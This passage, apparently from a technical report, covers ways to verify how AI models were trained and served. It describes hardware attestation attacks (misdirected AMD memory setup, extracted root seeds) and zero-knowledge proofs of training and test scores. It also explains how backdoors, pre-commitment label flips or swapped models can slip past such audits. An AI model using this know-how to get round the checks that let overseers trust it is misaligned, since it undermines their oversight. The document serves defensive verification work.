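New software is unlikely to fix these weaknesses. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. They describe two workarounds. Users can check that a processor is in a trusted data centre, or accept attestations only from particular processors whose location they know, but either way they again depend on the people who guard the building.

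The software attacks are more worrying for cloud customers because they can work remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that malicious firmware can misdirect the memory traffic that sets up AMD's protections. The setup fails, but the processor reports that it succeeded. The attack worked every time, and AMD released firmware updates. Five months later, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another attack on the same routing system. The root-seed attack is more fundamental because it extracts a secret that the processor's attestation depends on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) calls the protection of such secrets the cornerstone of this kind of computing.

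The AEGIS prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which none of the attacks in the table targeted. A router operator who rents a machine from Amazon normally has no physical access to it. Amazon does, so the user has to trust Amazon as well as the relay's code.

### Proofs that a training run was honest

A mathematical proof of training shows that a model came from a declared learning algorithm and a particular set of data, without requiring trust in the machine that trained it.

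The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights. A commitment, like a hash, fixes a file without revealing it. For each update, the trainer then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a calculation is correct without exposing the private data. The proof covers the model's predictions on a batch of examples, the gradient and the resulting change to the weights. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the proofs link together. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the trainer can fold the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

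If an opponent flipped a label after the commitment, the trainer could no longer produce a valid proof for the committed data. The proof would still be valid if the label was flipped before the commitment, just as a signature is valid on labels that were already false when signed. In reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to show that the declared verifier produced the scores used in the weight updates, because a proof of the updates alone would be valid for any scores.

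These proofs are slow to generate. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that the Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes for each update of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 updates would take about 104 days. They also mention a certificate for privacy-preserving training that can take around 100 hours on a standard set of small images.

Another system, zkDL, is much faster. It can prove an update to a network with 10 million parameters in less than a second, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). But a language model with 8 billion parameters is 800 times larger, and Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every update at that scale with current techniques. Proofs of fine-tuning may become feasible first, since some methods train only a small added part and leave the original model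 fixed.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the trainer prove the finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so nobody can adjust the model to suit the test. The trainer then proves what score the committed weights get on those texts, without revealing the weights.

In benchmarks of the models' main operations on 512-token texts, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so it describes a slightly different model from the original.

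The certificate doesn't cover the training data or the training program. Like any other test, it can miss flipped labels or a backdoor if the auditor's texts don't cover the affected topic or contain the trigger. The opponent could also give users a different model from the one the auditor tested. Preventing that requires a separate proof for each answer that it came from the committed weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes systems that can prove a whole generated answer at once, instead of proving the growing text again for every new token.
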